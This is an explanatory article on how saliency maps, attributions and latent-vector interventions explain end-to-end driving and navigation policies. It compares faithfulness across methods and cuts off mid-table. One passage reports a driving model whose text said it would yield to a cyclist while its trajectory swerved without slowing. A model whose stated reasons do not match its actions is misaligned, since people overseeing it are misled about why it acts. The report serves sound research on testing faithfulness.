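# Explaining end-to-end visual navigation policies with saliency maps and latent decision vectors

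## Policies that turn images into actions, and what it means to explain one

An end-to-end navigation policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs movement commands for a car or robot, such as a steering angle, a speed, or a path to follow over the next few seconds. The older design splits this job among modules that engineers build and test separately: one finds lanes and vehicles, another predicts where the vehicles will go, a third plans a path, and a fourth turns the path into commands for the wheel and pedals. An end-to-end policy uses a single network whose parts all learn together from driving. Its designers no longer have to decide in advance which features of a road matter, but they lose the intermediate results that they could once read and check. Most attempts to explain these policies try to recover some of this information.

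The idea goes back at least to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a network with 30 hidden units that steered a vehicle from a low-resolution picture of the road. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) name PilotNet as the modern reference point for steering from a camera. A group at the chip company NVIDIA built PilotNet in 2015 and 2016, and the network is small enough to describe in full.

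### Learning to steer from a human driver

PilotNet was trained by imitation learning, which uses recordings of what an expert saw and did to adjust a network until its outputs match the expert's. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) fixed three cameras behind a windscreen, logged the driver's steering command alongside the video, and collected about 72 hours of driving. They wrote the command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite, but 1/r is zero. A curve with a radius of 50 metres gives −0.02 to the left and +0.02 to the right.

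Write o for an image (the observation), π(o) for the network's output and a for the driver's command. Training looks for the weights that make the mean squared error as small as possible over N recorded frames:

L = (1/N) Σ (π(oᵢ) − aᵢ)²

The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would change L, and the training program then shifts each of the roughly 250,000 weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. Nobody labels lane markings or kerbs, and the steering command is the only training signal.

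Recordings of good driving were not enough, because careful drivers rarely stray, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The NVIDIA group added images that simulate a car off-centre or at an angle to the road, each paired with a command that would bring it back within two seconds.

The network normalises the image in a fixed step, then passes it through five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. In a fully connected layer, every output can depend on every input. The last layer outputs one number, 1/r.

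### Layers, activations and latent vectors

A layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. Each result is called an activation, and the list of activations at an internal layer is called a latent vector.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lists the layer sizes of a later, larger PilotNet. An image enters as 3 × 113 × 209 values, about 71,000 numbers. The last convolutional layer holds 256 grids of 4 × 10 cells, or 10,240 numbers, and the fully connected layers reduce these to 256, 256, 128 and then 96 before the output. Position in the 4 × 10 grids still corresponds to position in the image, so a cell at the top left depends mainly on the top left of the image. The vector of 256 numbers no longer has this correspondence, so nobody can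 lay it over the image to see what it refers to.

One can cut a network at any layer and write h = f(o) and π(o) = g(h), where h is the latent vector at the cut, f is everything before it and g is everything after. PilotNet's designers thought of its convolutional layers roughly as perception (f) and its fully connected layers as control (g), but they conceded in 2016 that end-to-end training allows no clean break between the two. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) repeat the point in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, which also presents a saliency method for PilotNet.

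The missing boundary makes faults harder to locate. Suppose a modular car drifts to the left. Its lane detector outputs a distance to the left-hand line, say 1.6 metres, which an engineer can check against the real distance. If the two match, the fault lies in a later module. With PilotNet, the engineer has 256 numbers without names or units. Training rewarded only the final command, so the distance to the line might be in one of those numbers, spread across all of them, or absent. When Bojarski and colleagues plotted the activations of the first two layers in 2016, they found the outline of an unpaved road in one example and mostly noise for a picture of a forest. This is decent evidence that the early layers respond to road edges, but it doesn't show how much the steering depends on them.

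Policies in 2026 are rather different. Planners such as GTRS and iPad, which Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) describe in *Driving the Wrong Way*, generate or refine many candidate trajectories, compute a latent vector for each, and score them to choose among them. The indoor robot in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) has a recurrent policy that updates a memory vector at every time step and uses it to pick one of 28 speed-and-turn commands. This policy learned by trial and reward in a simulator instead of by imitation. Vision-language-action models write text about the scene before they output a trajectory.

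Many newer driving systems keep intermediate structure, such as a list of detected objects or an overhead map of the scene that an engineer can inspect. In their survey, Guan and colleagues argue that "end-to-end" now means joint training towards the final driving behaviour and no longer implies a lack of such structure. They also warn that a jointly trained system can be harder to debug than a modular one when it fails, and that joint training leaves room for shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own speed while underusing the cameras.

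### Plausible and faithful explanations

A post-hoc explanation is a claim about a policy's behaviour, made after training and without changing the policy, and it can be false. It may be a saliency map, which scores each region of the image by its supposed importance for the action, or an interpretation of a latent vector, such as "these activations carry the decision to turn left".

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language software, but its distinction between plausible and faithful explanations applies directly to driving policies. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. For example, a program could ignore the driving policy, run an ordinary lane detector on the camera image and paint the lane lines bright green. Passengers would find the picture equally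 convincing whether the policy followed the lines or ignored them and followed the car in front. A map that highlights a patch of shadow looks like a mistake, but it may be an accurate report of a badly trained policy.

An explanation can help people without showing how the model reached its answer, so helpfulness is not a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings as a measure of faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. They also reject comparison with human-made answer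 keys, because a faithful explanation of a model's mistake should look wrong to a person, as when a shadow causes a car to start leaving the road.

### The effect of a region, and of an internal vector

What can stand in for human judgement is an intervention, a deliberate change followed by a measurement. Take a region R of the image, replace its pixels with something else, and run the policy again. The effect of R is the change in the action:

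effect(R) = |π(o) − π(o with R replaced)|

A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it ranks regions by these effects. In an invented example, a policy outputs 1/r = −0.010 on a gentle left-hand bend, and an engineer paints over three regions in turn.

| Region replaced | New output | Effect | Rank in map A | Rank in map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left kerb | −0.004 | 0.006 | 1 | 2 |
| Parked car | −0.008 | 0.002 | 2 | 1 |
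| Billboard | −0.010 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Map A ranks all three pairs of regions correctly, and map B ranks two of the three correctly, so map B is less faithful but still has some value. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend grading faithfulness by degree in this way. They argue that any explanation simplifies the model it describes, so a critic can always find some input on which the two disagree, and calling an explanation "not faithful" is therefore not very informative. When the output is a trajectory, the average distance between the old and new paths can replace the difference in 1/r.

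One weakness of this definition is that the result depends on what replaces R, because a replacement such as a grey rectangle on the road is itself unusual in a camera image. The definition also treats regions one at a time. If a policy can keep its lane using either the left-hand or the right-hand line, removing just one may not change its action, so each line gets an effect of zero even though removing both may change the action completely. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption behind such tests, that different parts of the input contribute independently, but decline to endorse it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, argues more broadly that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness by proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can differ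 across tasks and models. The effect of a region is one such proxy, though it has the advantage of being exactly defined.

The same recipe works inside the network. With h the latent vector at a chosen layer and g the remaining layers, the effect of the i-th activation is

effect(i) = |g(h) − g(h with hᵢ replaced)|

and one can replace several activations, or all of h, in the same way. Motzkus and Bernhard use a version of this on features that they extract from a planner's latent vector. They set one feature to its average value over the dataset, record how far each of the planner's scores moves, and average the movement over many samples. A reading of a latent vector makes a more specific prediction than a saliency map does. If certain activations really carry the choice of manoeuvre, then replacing their left-turn values with right-turn values should make the policy turn right, and a change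 of some other kind would count against the reading.

### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

The question of what it means to explain a policy is unusually clear for vision-language-action models, because their intermediate steps are sentences. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies driving models that write a scene description, then a justification, then a manoeuvre such as "lane keeping" or "turn right", and finally output a trajectory. The paper distinguishes two standards that this text might meet.

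Behavioural faithfulness concerns whether the description fits the image, the justification follows from the description, and the trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre, all of which an observer can check from the outputs alone. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the text cause the action, and testing it takes an intervention. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the trajectory must turn right, and the image must not be able to bring it back into the lane by another route.

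Foutter and colleagues show that, given a perfect judge of consistency, every mechanistically faithful policy passes the behavioural checks. Failing them can therefore expose an unfaithful explanation, but passing them doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. A policy could compute a right turn directly from the image and separately write "turn right" from the same image. The two would be consistent on every frame even though the sentence had no effect on the action.

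Even the weaker standard is hard to meet. The same group used an image generator to add hazards to 66 driving scenes. In one scene with a cyclist in the road, an open-source model called Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, but its trajectory swerved without slowing. Across the scenes, the model's text responded properly to the hazard in 16.9 per cent of cases and its trajectory in 15.4 per cent, but both did so, for the stated reason, in only 4.6 per cent. The paper presents these figures as a rough indication because another AI model judged the responses and none of the tested models had been trained on generated images. Readers can check the cyclist mismatch without relying on the AI judge by comparing the text with the trajectory.

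### Open loop and closed loop

Every test so far has used a single frame or a set of recorded frames. In this open-loop testing, an evaluator compares the policy's action on each recorded image with the driver's, and the policy's action doesn't affect the next image. In closed-loop testing, the action moves the car, on a road or in a simulator, and so determines the next image.

A small error behaves very differently in the two settings. Let a car travel at 20 metres per second down a straight road with ten frames a second, and let the policy put out 1/r = 0.0005 where the right answer is 0. In open loop the error is 0.0005 on every frame and never gets worse, because each recorded image shows the car back in the middle of its lane. In closed loop the car follows a circle with a radius of 2 kilometres. After x metres it has moved sideways by about x²/4000 metres:

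- 1 millimetre after one frame
- 10 centimetres after one second
- 40 centimetres after two seconds
- a full metre after a little over three seconds

This assumes that the error stays constant. In practice, the view from the edge of the lane may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the error also grows.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe the problem in general terms. A policy that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts for itself. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, multiplying ε by T gives 0.1 expected mistakes, but the worst case is 10. To correct this, they let the policy act, ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and retrain it on the enlarged dataset.

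In their 2020 report, Bojarski and colleagues in the PilotNet group recall that an early network on a small wheeled robot followed a bicycle path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. They suspected that the network had learned to recover from sideways shifts but not from pointing in the wrong direction. Adding rotated images to the training data fixed the drift.

They also used a closed-loop simulator made from recorded video, which warps each frame to show the view from wherever the network's commands have put the car. When the car is more than a metre off-centre, the simulator counts a human intervention and puts the car back. Many published driving results still rest on open-loop scores, although *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors and the ability to recover among the things these scores cannot measure. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict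 Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) credits Dauner and colleagues with the first systematic analysis to find that open-loop trajectory scores fail to predict closed-loop performance.

The effect of a region, as defined above, is an open-loop quantity when an engineer measures it on a recorded frame, so it gives the change in one action but not where the car ends up. A region whose removal shifts 1/r by 0.0005 would be near the bottom of any ranking, but a shift of that size carries the car a metre sideways in about three seconds if it persists. Conversely, a region with a large effect on one frame may hardly alter the car's path if the policy corrects itself on the next.

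## Saliency maps computed from activations and gradients

Several methods build a saliency map from a network's activations, its gradients, or both. The network already computes its activations whenever it produces a command, and backpropagation can calculate the gradients, which measure how the command would respond to a small change in each pixel. These methods take less computation than replacing one image region at a time, which requires a new run of the policy for every region.

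### VisualBackProp

The NVIDIA group behind PilotNet wanted a debugging tool that could run in real time. Their method, *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016), multiplies together the activations of deep and shallow layers in a convolutional network. It is based on the intuition that deep layers contain less information that is irrelevant to the output, but have coarser grids than shallow layers.

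Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one grid of activations, called a feature map. Once the network has computed its command, the algorithm does the following:

1. It averages the feature maps within each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. It enlarges the deepest averaged grid to the size of the grid one layer nearer the image. The enlargement is a deconvolution, which spreads each cell over the patch that the cell came from, with all weights set to 1 and all biases to 0.
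3. It multiplies the enlarged grid, cell by cell, by the averaged grid of that nearer layer.
4. It repeats the enlarging and multiplying until it reaches the image.
5. It rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the deepest averaged grid is a strip of two cells, 0.5 and 0.1, and the next shallower grid is a strip of four, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. With a filter two cells wide and a stride of two, the deep strip is enlarged to 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and multiplying the two strips cell by cell gives 0.10, 0.40, 0.09 and 0.03. The third cell had the strongest shallow activation, 0.9, but its product is far below that of its left-hand neighbour because the deep layer responded weakly there.

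When Bojarski and colleagues applied the method to PilotNet in 2017, it highlighted solid and dashed lane lines and the bases of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a crosswalk. It highlighted the parked cars along the edge of a street with no painted lanes, and the grass verge on another road. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the group believed no such vehicle was in the training data. A human driver would use all of these cues, so the maps are plausible. The evidence that they are faithful is that shifting the highlighted pixels changed the steering far more than shifting the background did.

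The 2016 experiments used two other steering networks and driving footage from the online-education company Udacity. As training went on, the maps came to highlight lane markings. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left marking disappears and the highlighting moves to the right one. In a sharp turn where the predicted wheel angle was wrong by more than 20 degrees, the map highlighted only a poor cue.

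VisualBackProp took 2.0 milliseconds per map on a laptop graphics card. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that distributes the network's output backward through its layers, took 24.6 milliseconds and produced similar-looking maps. Bojarski and colleagues acknowledge that there was no standard way to score such methods. The similarity is only weak evidence that the maps are accurate, since both methods could be wrong.

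### What the theorem proves

Bojarski and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. They treat the network as a set of channels through which pixel values flow to the last convolutional layer. A path P from pixel X to that layer crosses one connection, e, at each layer, and they define the pixel's contribution as

φ(X) = γ(X) Σ_P Π_e wₑ · aₑ / (aₑ + bₑ)

Here γ(X) is the value of the pixel, wₑ is the learned weight of a connection, aₑ is the activation of the neuron that the connection leads to, and bₑ is that neuron's bias. The bias acts as a threshold that the neuron subtracts from its input, so aₑ/(aₑ + bₑ) is the fraction of the input that gets through. They then prove that VisualBackProp computes

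φ_VBP(X) = c · γ(X) Σ_P Π_e aₑ

where c is a single constant for the whole network. The learned weights have gone, and only activations remain.

Converting φ_VBP to φ requires multiplying by wₑ/(aₑ + bₑ) at every connection and then dividing by c. As the paper says, dividing by c is harmless because it rescales every pixel equally. But the other factor varies between connections, so it can't be a common rescaling. The paper says separately that this difference is small in practice because small filters leave few paths from each pixel.

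This remark is hard to accept. One of the two Udacity networks has ten convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters. A pixel away from the border feeds 288 neurons in the first layer (nine positions for each of 32 filters) and reaches the second layer by about 20,000 paths. It reaches the tenth layer by more than 10²⁴ paths, although those through inactive neurons contribute nothing. Even if each pixel had only one path, different pixels would still have different factors.

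The error appears even in a single neuron. Suppose two pixels, both of value 1, feed a neuron with weights 0.9 and −0.1 and no bias, so that its activation is 0.8. By the definition of φ, the pixels contribute 0.9 and −0.1, but VisualBackProp gives both of them 0.8. Correcting these values would require multiplying one by 1.125 and the other by −0.125, so no single constant can correct both. These networks also use ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Their activations are therefore never negative, so VisualBackProp can't show that a pixel lowered an activation.

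In a footnote, the paper suggests that φ might increase almost monotonically with φ_VBP, which would preserve the ranking of the pixels, and leaves the question to future work. This may be roughly true of many trained networks, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

A larger limitation of both VisualBackProp and φ is that their formulas stop at the last convolutional layer, so the maps don't reflect the fully connected layers or the steering command. Reversing the sign of PilotNet's output would make the car turn left where it used to turn right, but VisualBackProp would produce the same map. The map would also stay the same if the fully connected weights were set to zero or, as in some tests of saliency methods, randomized.

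The method therefore depends on the intuition that the deepest feature maps contain little except what the controller uses. Training gives this some support, since steering error is the only signal that shapes the filters. But training doesn't have to push an irrelevant activation down to zero, because a zero weight in the next layer makes it harmless. Take a toy policy with

steering = 1.0 × lane + 0.0 × tree

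where the lane activation is 0.4 and the tree activation is 0.9. A map made from activations ranks the tree above the lane. Removing the tree leaves the steering at 0.4, however, while removing the lane reduces it to 0.

### The gradient of a steering command

The plain gradient does take the controller into account. Write y for the output under study and xᵢ for the value of pixel i. The map is

gᵢ = ∂y/∂xᵢ

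which is the rate at which y changes as the pixel becomes brighter. One backward pass through the network gives this for every pixel. In the toy policy, the gradient is 1.0 for the lane and 0.0 for the tree, which agrees with the result of removing them.

The formula needs y to be a single number. For an image classifier, y is usually the score of one class, and a positive gradient means that brightening the pixel raises that score. For a steering command y = 1/r, which is negative to the left and positive to the right, a positive gradient means that brightening the pixel moves the command to the right. This tightens a right turn and makes a left turn gentler. A map that shows only the size of the gradient doesn't show whether brightening a pixel moves the command left or right.

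*Immersive Explainability* (2025) applies the plain gradient to a robot that navigates by lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, and explains only its forward speed. Most of the gradients were near zero or positive, so longer distance readings raised the speed and nearby obstacles lowered it. The sign is easy to interpret here because the input is a distance. With a camera, the input is brightness, so a white line and a dark crack that affect a car's driving in the same way can have gradients of opposite sign.

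A trajectory contains many numbers, and the analyst has to choose which one to use as y. The car's sideways position after two seconds and its speed at that moment may have quite different maps. If the planner scores several candidate trajectories, y can be the winning score, but the difference between the two best scores better explains why the car took one path and not the other. Suppose the two best candidates score 0.8 and 0.7, and the clear road ahead adds 0.3 to each. The clear road then adds 0.3 to the winning score but doesn't change the difference, so it plays no part in the choice between the two.

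Changing the target can change a saliency map drastically. *Towards Explainable Embodied AI* (Jain, 2021) examined a policy for a simulated household robot that follows written instructions. When the policy chose to open a fridge, the map for that action had high scores around the fridge's handle. An expert would have turned right in the same frame, and the map for turning right had its lowest scores in that area. An activation map has no target, so it would be identical for both actions.

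Gradient maps of steering networks have had mixed results. In *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, Du, Guo and Simpson (2019) trained NVIDIA's architecture with three levels of artificial distortion in the training images. The network with the least distortion had the lowest error, 0.09, and its map showed lane markers. The network with the most distortion had an error of 0.19, not much better than always predicting a straight course, and its map was almost blank. The gradients of a different network, which processed short video sequences, clustered around road markers but also around other vehicles and their shadows.

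The best network in the study was a large one that other researchers had first trained to classify photographs. Its map showed regularly spaced blotches as well as road markers, and Du and colleagues suspected that the blotches were artefacts of the architecture. They may be right, but the blotches could also mark parts of the image that the network used.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel gradients tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM works on the feature maps instead, usually those of the last convolutional layer, and combines their activations with gradients. Write A_k(i, j) for the activation of feature map k at cell (i, j), and Z for the number of cells in the grid. The method first computes one weight for each feature map,

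α_k = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

and then adds up the weighted maps:

M(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

If each detector in the toy policy is treated as a one-cell feature map, Grad-CAM gives 0.4 to the lane and 0 to the tree. The fully connected layers now affect the map, since the gradient passes through them. However, the map is coarse. The final grid of the larger PilotNet has 4 × 10 cells, so each cell covers about 28 × 21 pixels. Bojarski and colleagues mention this coarseness as a drawback.

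Taking the maximum with zero in a classifier keeps only the regions that raise the score of a class. With a steering command, the same step keeps only the regions that push to the right, so one has to run the method again on −y to see those that push to the left. Keeping the signed values shows both in a single run.

Averaging the gradients causes a more serious problem, because steering depends on where things are. For example, a feature map that responds to lane lines might have a left-hand cell and a right-hand cell, with the steering command y equal to the left activation minus the right. The gradients are +1 and −1, so their average is 0 and Grad-CAM gives a blank map whatever the activations are. If the activations are 0.8 and 0.2, the command is 0.6, and removing the left-hand line would change it by 0.8. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature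 maps gives +0.8 and −0.2, which is correct for this policy.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient describes small changes, and it can miss the effect of a large one. Consider a policy whose output levels off at full lock:

steering = tanh(3x)

Suppose a policy's steering output is tanh(3x), where x is the strength of some road feature and x = 1 on the current frame. The output is 0.995, but its gradient with respect to x is only about 0.03 because tanh flattens as it approaches 1. Removing the feature, by setting x to 0, reduces the output to 0. A gradient map would therefore leave this feature almost dark even though the whole turn depends on it.

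Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The user picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and the method adds up the gradients on the straight line from x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the tanh example with a baseline of 0, the gradient along the way is as follows:

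| α | Gradient of tanh(3x) at x = α |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.03 |

The exact integral is 0.995, the same as the effect of removing the feature. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and the trapezium rule on these five gives 0.994.

This agreement is an instance of a property called completeness, which means that the attributions of all the inputs always add up to y(x) − y(x′), the difference between the output on the actual input and on the baseline. For PilotNet, they would add up to the steering command for this frame minus the command for the baseline image, and a positive attribution would mean that the pixel's departure from the baseline moved the command to the right. But completeness fixes only the total, so when there are many pixels, one pixel's attribution need not equal the effect of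 removing that pixel alone.

Integrated gradients can still be noisy. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) attributes the noise to saturation, meaning that many points on the line lie where the output hardly changes. In the tanh example, the last quarter of the line contributes only 0.017 of the total. The intermediate images may also be unlike anything in a driving policy's training data. Near a black baseline, for example, the input is a road scene at a few per cent of its normal brightness, but the policy's response to it still goes into the map.

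### The choice of baseline

Most image classifiers give a black image scores close to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with a near-zero score because the attributions then add up to the output itself, and one can interpret them without referring to the baseline. This is harder to apply to steering, because a command of zero means "drive straight on", which is itself a decision, and a policy might well output a different command for a black image.

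Nor does a zero output single out one baseline. Take an invented policy that looks at two patches of the image:

steering = 0.5 × lane line − 0.5 × shadow

The lane line has brightness 0.6, and the shadow under a parked car has brightness 0. The command is 0.30. The policy is linear, so its gradients are the same everywhere, and each attribution is the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline.

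| Baseline image | Output on baseline | Lane line | Shadow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | +0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0 | +0.05 | +0.25 | 0.30 |
| White (1) | 0 | −0.20 | +0.50 | 0.30 |

All three baselines give an output of zero, and all three sums are correct. But the lane line is the only cause of the turn in the first row, is a minor cause in the second, and acts against the turn in the third.

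The black baseline hides the shadow completely. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates integrated gradients into the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. A pixel that matches the baseline has a distance of zero, so it gets no attribution however large the gradients are. This is a problem for driving, where tyres, shadows and wet asphalt are all dark. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes the alternative of averaging the maps from several random-noise baselines.

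Jain also had to choose reference inputs when explaining policies trained by reinforcement learning. One policy balanced a pole on a moving cart, using the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed as inputs. Jain used DeepSHAP, a method related to integrated gradients that compares an input with a set of reference inputs. For an image classifier, this set is often the training data. A reinforcement learning policy generates its own training data, which early in training consists mostly of starting positions, so Jain took the reference states from runs of the fully trained policy.

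Over many steps, the pole's angular speed was the most important input, but at the first step of one run, the cart's position had the largest attribution. The output for the chosen action at that step was below the reference average, because starting positions are rare in a long run. A reference set made of starting positions would have changed the average, and therefore the sum of the attributions.

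Jain concludes that attributions for the same policy are sensitive to the choice of baseline. More computation cannot fix this because, as the table above shows, each baseline sets a different comparison. For example, an attribution can explain why the policy chose this command rather than the one for a black image, or rather than its average command. A saliency map therefore cannot be fully interpreted without its baseline.

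### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs neither a baseline image nor gradients. It begins with the output and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer, then divides each neuron's share in turn until it reaches the pixels. A common version of the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ, with zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zⱼ is its total input. Each neuron i in the previous layer receives a share of Rⱼ proportional to aᵢwᵢⱼ, its contribution to zⱼ. The positive number ε prevents division by a value close to zero, but it also causes a little relevance to be lost.

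Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the network's output and distributes it among the input pixels. In a steering network, the output is the steering command, so positive relevance means that a pixel pushes the command to the right. This causes a problem on straight roads. Suppose the left-hand line contributes +0.5 to the command and the right-hand line contributes −0.5. The command is then 0, so LRP has no relevance to distribute and gives both lines a relevance of 0, even though removing either line would change the command by 0.5.

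If ε is 0 and the relevance starts from the activations of the last convolutional layer, the LRP rule gives exactly φ, the contribution that Bojarski and colleagues define in the theory behind VisualBackProp. LRP therefore keeps the learned weights that VisualBackProp drops. When it starts from the steering command, it also includes the fully connected layers. It can also start from one internal activation, which gives a map for a single feature.

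The scores for the two toy policies look like this, with 0 as the baseline and as the value after removal, and with LRP passing relevance through tanh unchanged:

| Method | Lane (0.4) | Tree (0.9) | x in tanh(3x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation alone | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 1.0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.4 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4 | 0 | 0.995 |
| LRP | 0.4 | 0 | 0.995 |
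| Effect of removal | 0.4 | 0 | 0.995 |

Integrated gradients and LRP match the effects of removal in every column, but these policies are very simple. For example, neither policy has two features that can substitute for each other, which is the case where attributions are most likely to differ from the effects of removal.

### Comparisons on recent planners

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to much larger policies. *TuringPAI* (2026) presents a driving model from the carmaker XPeng that plans a trajectory from seven cameras. The paper uses integrated gradients to compare two versions of the model's image-processing layers. In a daytime left turn, the maps for both versions highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. In a left turn at night, both highlighted the traffic signal and the back of the vehicle ahead. The version that passes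 on less image data had more concentrated maps, with weaker responses to sky and buildings. This qualitative comparison shows that the two versions have similar maps, but not whether the trajectory depends on the highlighted objects.

*Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) reports scores for robots that follow written directions through buildings. The table gives its combined scores on R2R and RxR, two standard sets of directions. The paper's own method weights attention maps by gradients, and DEX-AR is another gradient-based method.

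| Method | R2R | RxR |
|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 23.7 | 28.2 |
| The paper's own method | 36.9 | 34.1 |

These policies choose from a list of actions, so y can be the log-probability of the chosen action, and a positive attribution again means support for that action. Grad-CAM was designed for classification, which is more like choosing from a list than predicting a steering angle, so its second place here may not carry over to steering.

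*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison for driving planners. It tests three methods on three six-camera planners. Each method masks parts of the images and runs the planner again. RISE masks regions at random, EAGLE searches step by step for the regions that matter most, and the group's own method searches large regions first and then looks inside them.

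The search uses the distance between the new trajectory and the original one as the quantity to explain. This distance takes every point of the trajectory into account but doesn't show whether the trajectory moved left or right, so the map shows only how much a region matters. A plain gradient also wouldn't work with this measure, because the squared distance has its minimum, zero, on the original image, where its gradient is therefore zero for every pixel.

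The scores below come from a random sample of 1,000 frames. For the insertion score, the evaluator reveals the highest-ranked regions first and measures how quickly the original trajectory returns, so higher is better. For the deletion score, the evaluator removes those regions first, and lower is better. Each cell lists insertion, deletion and seconds per frame.

| Method | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
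|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.652 / 0.424 / 320 | 0.735 / 0.340 / 1,539 | 0.594 / 0.252 / 203 |
| EAGLE | 0.813 / 0.151 / 1,289 | 0.876 / 0.153 / 6,361 | 0.836 / 0.082 / 658 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.769 / 0.210 / 268 | 0.776 / 0.154 / 1,270 | 0.778 / 0.109 / 174 |

EAGLE has the best scores on every planner, though its lead in deletion on UniAD is negligible. The group's method comes second and takes about a fifth to a quarter as long as EAGLE. The tests favour these two search methods over RISE. The group's search looks for regions that preserve the trajectory when kept and change it when removed, which is almost exactly what insertion and deletion measure.

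The comparison includes no gradient method, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a planner's developers would lose by using one. They would certainly save time, since even the fastest method in the table takes almost three minutes per frame. Yang and colleagues suggest gradient-based or hybrid methods as a way to reach real-time speed.

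## Attention weights shown as maps

Many newer policies contain attention layers, which multiply each region of the image by a weight before passing it to the next layer. The policy already computes these weights on every frame, so showing them as a saliency map takes almost no extra computation and, unlike gradient methods, requires no backward pass.

Take an image that convolutional layers have reduced to a grid of cells, with a latent vector xᵢ at each cell. The attention layer computes a score sᵢ for each cell and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

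αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Three cells with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer multiplies each cell's vector by its weight and usually adds up the results. Researchers say that a layer "attends to" the cells with large weights, which means only that it multiplies their vectors by larger numbers.

The attention weights are part of the calculation that produces the action, and training adjusts them to reduce the driving error. This suggests, but does not prove, that the policy depends on the cells with large weights and can do without the rest.

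### Kim and Canny's steering model

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) was one of the earliest driving studies to use attention maps, and it also tested them. Kim and Canny shrank each video frame to 80 × 160 pixels and passed it through five convolutional layers based on PilotNet's, which produced a grid of 10 × 20 cells, each holding 64 numbers.

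An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from frame to frame, then predicts 1/r. A cell's score depends on its own 64 numbers and on the LSTM's memory, so the same frame can produce different maps depending on the frames before it. Earlier attention models added the weighted vectors together, which discards information about where each one came from. Kim and Canny instead kept all 200 weighted vectors side by side and gave the LSTM all 12,800 numbers.

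The model's training and test data came from three sets of driving video from California, one each from Comma.ai, Udacity, and a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley (HCE). The errors below are mean errors in steering angle on test data. The network without attention has the same convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The ranges cover three strengths of a training term that encourages the attention to spread over more of the image.

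| Dataset | Frames | Hours | Driving | Error without attention | Error with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 522,434 | 7 | Highway and urban, day and night | 2.54° | 2.44–2.56° |
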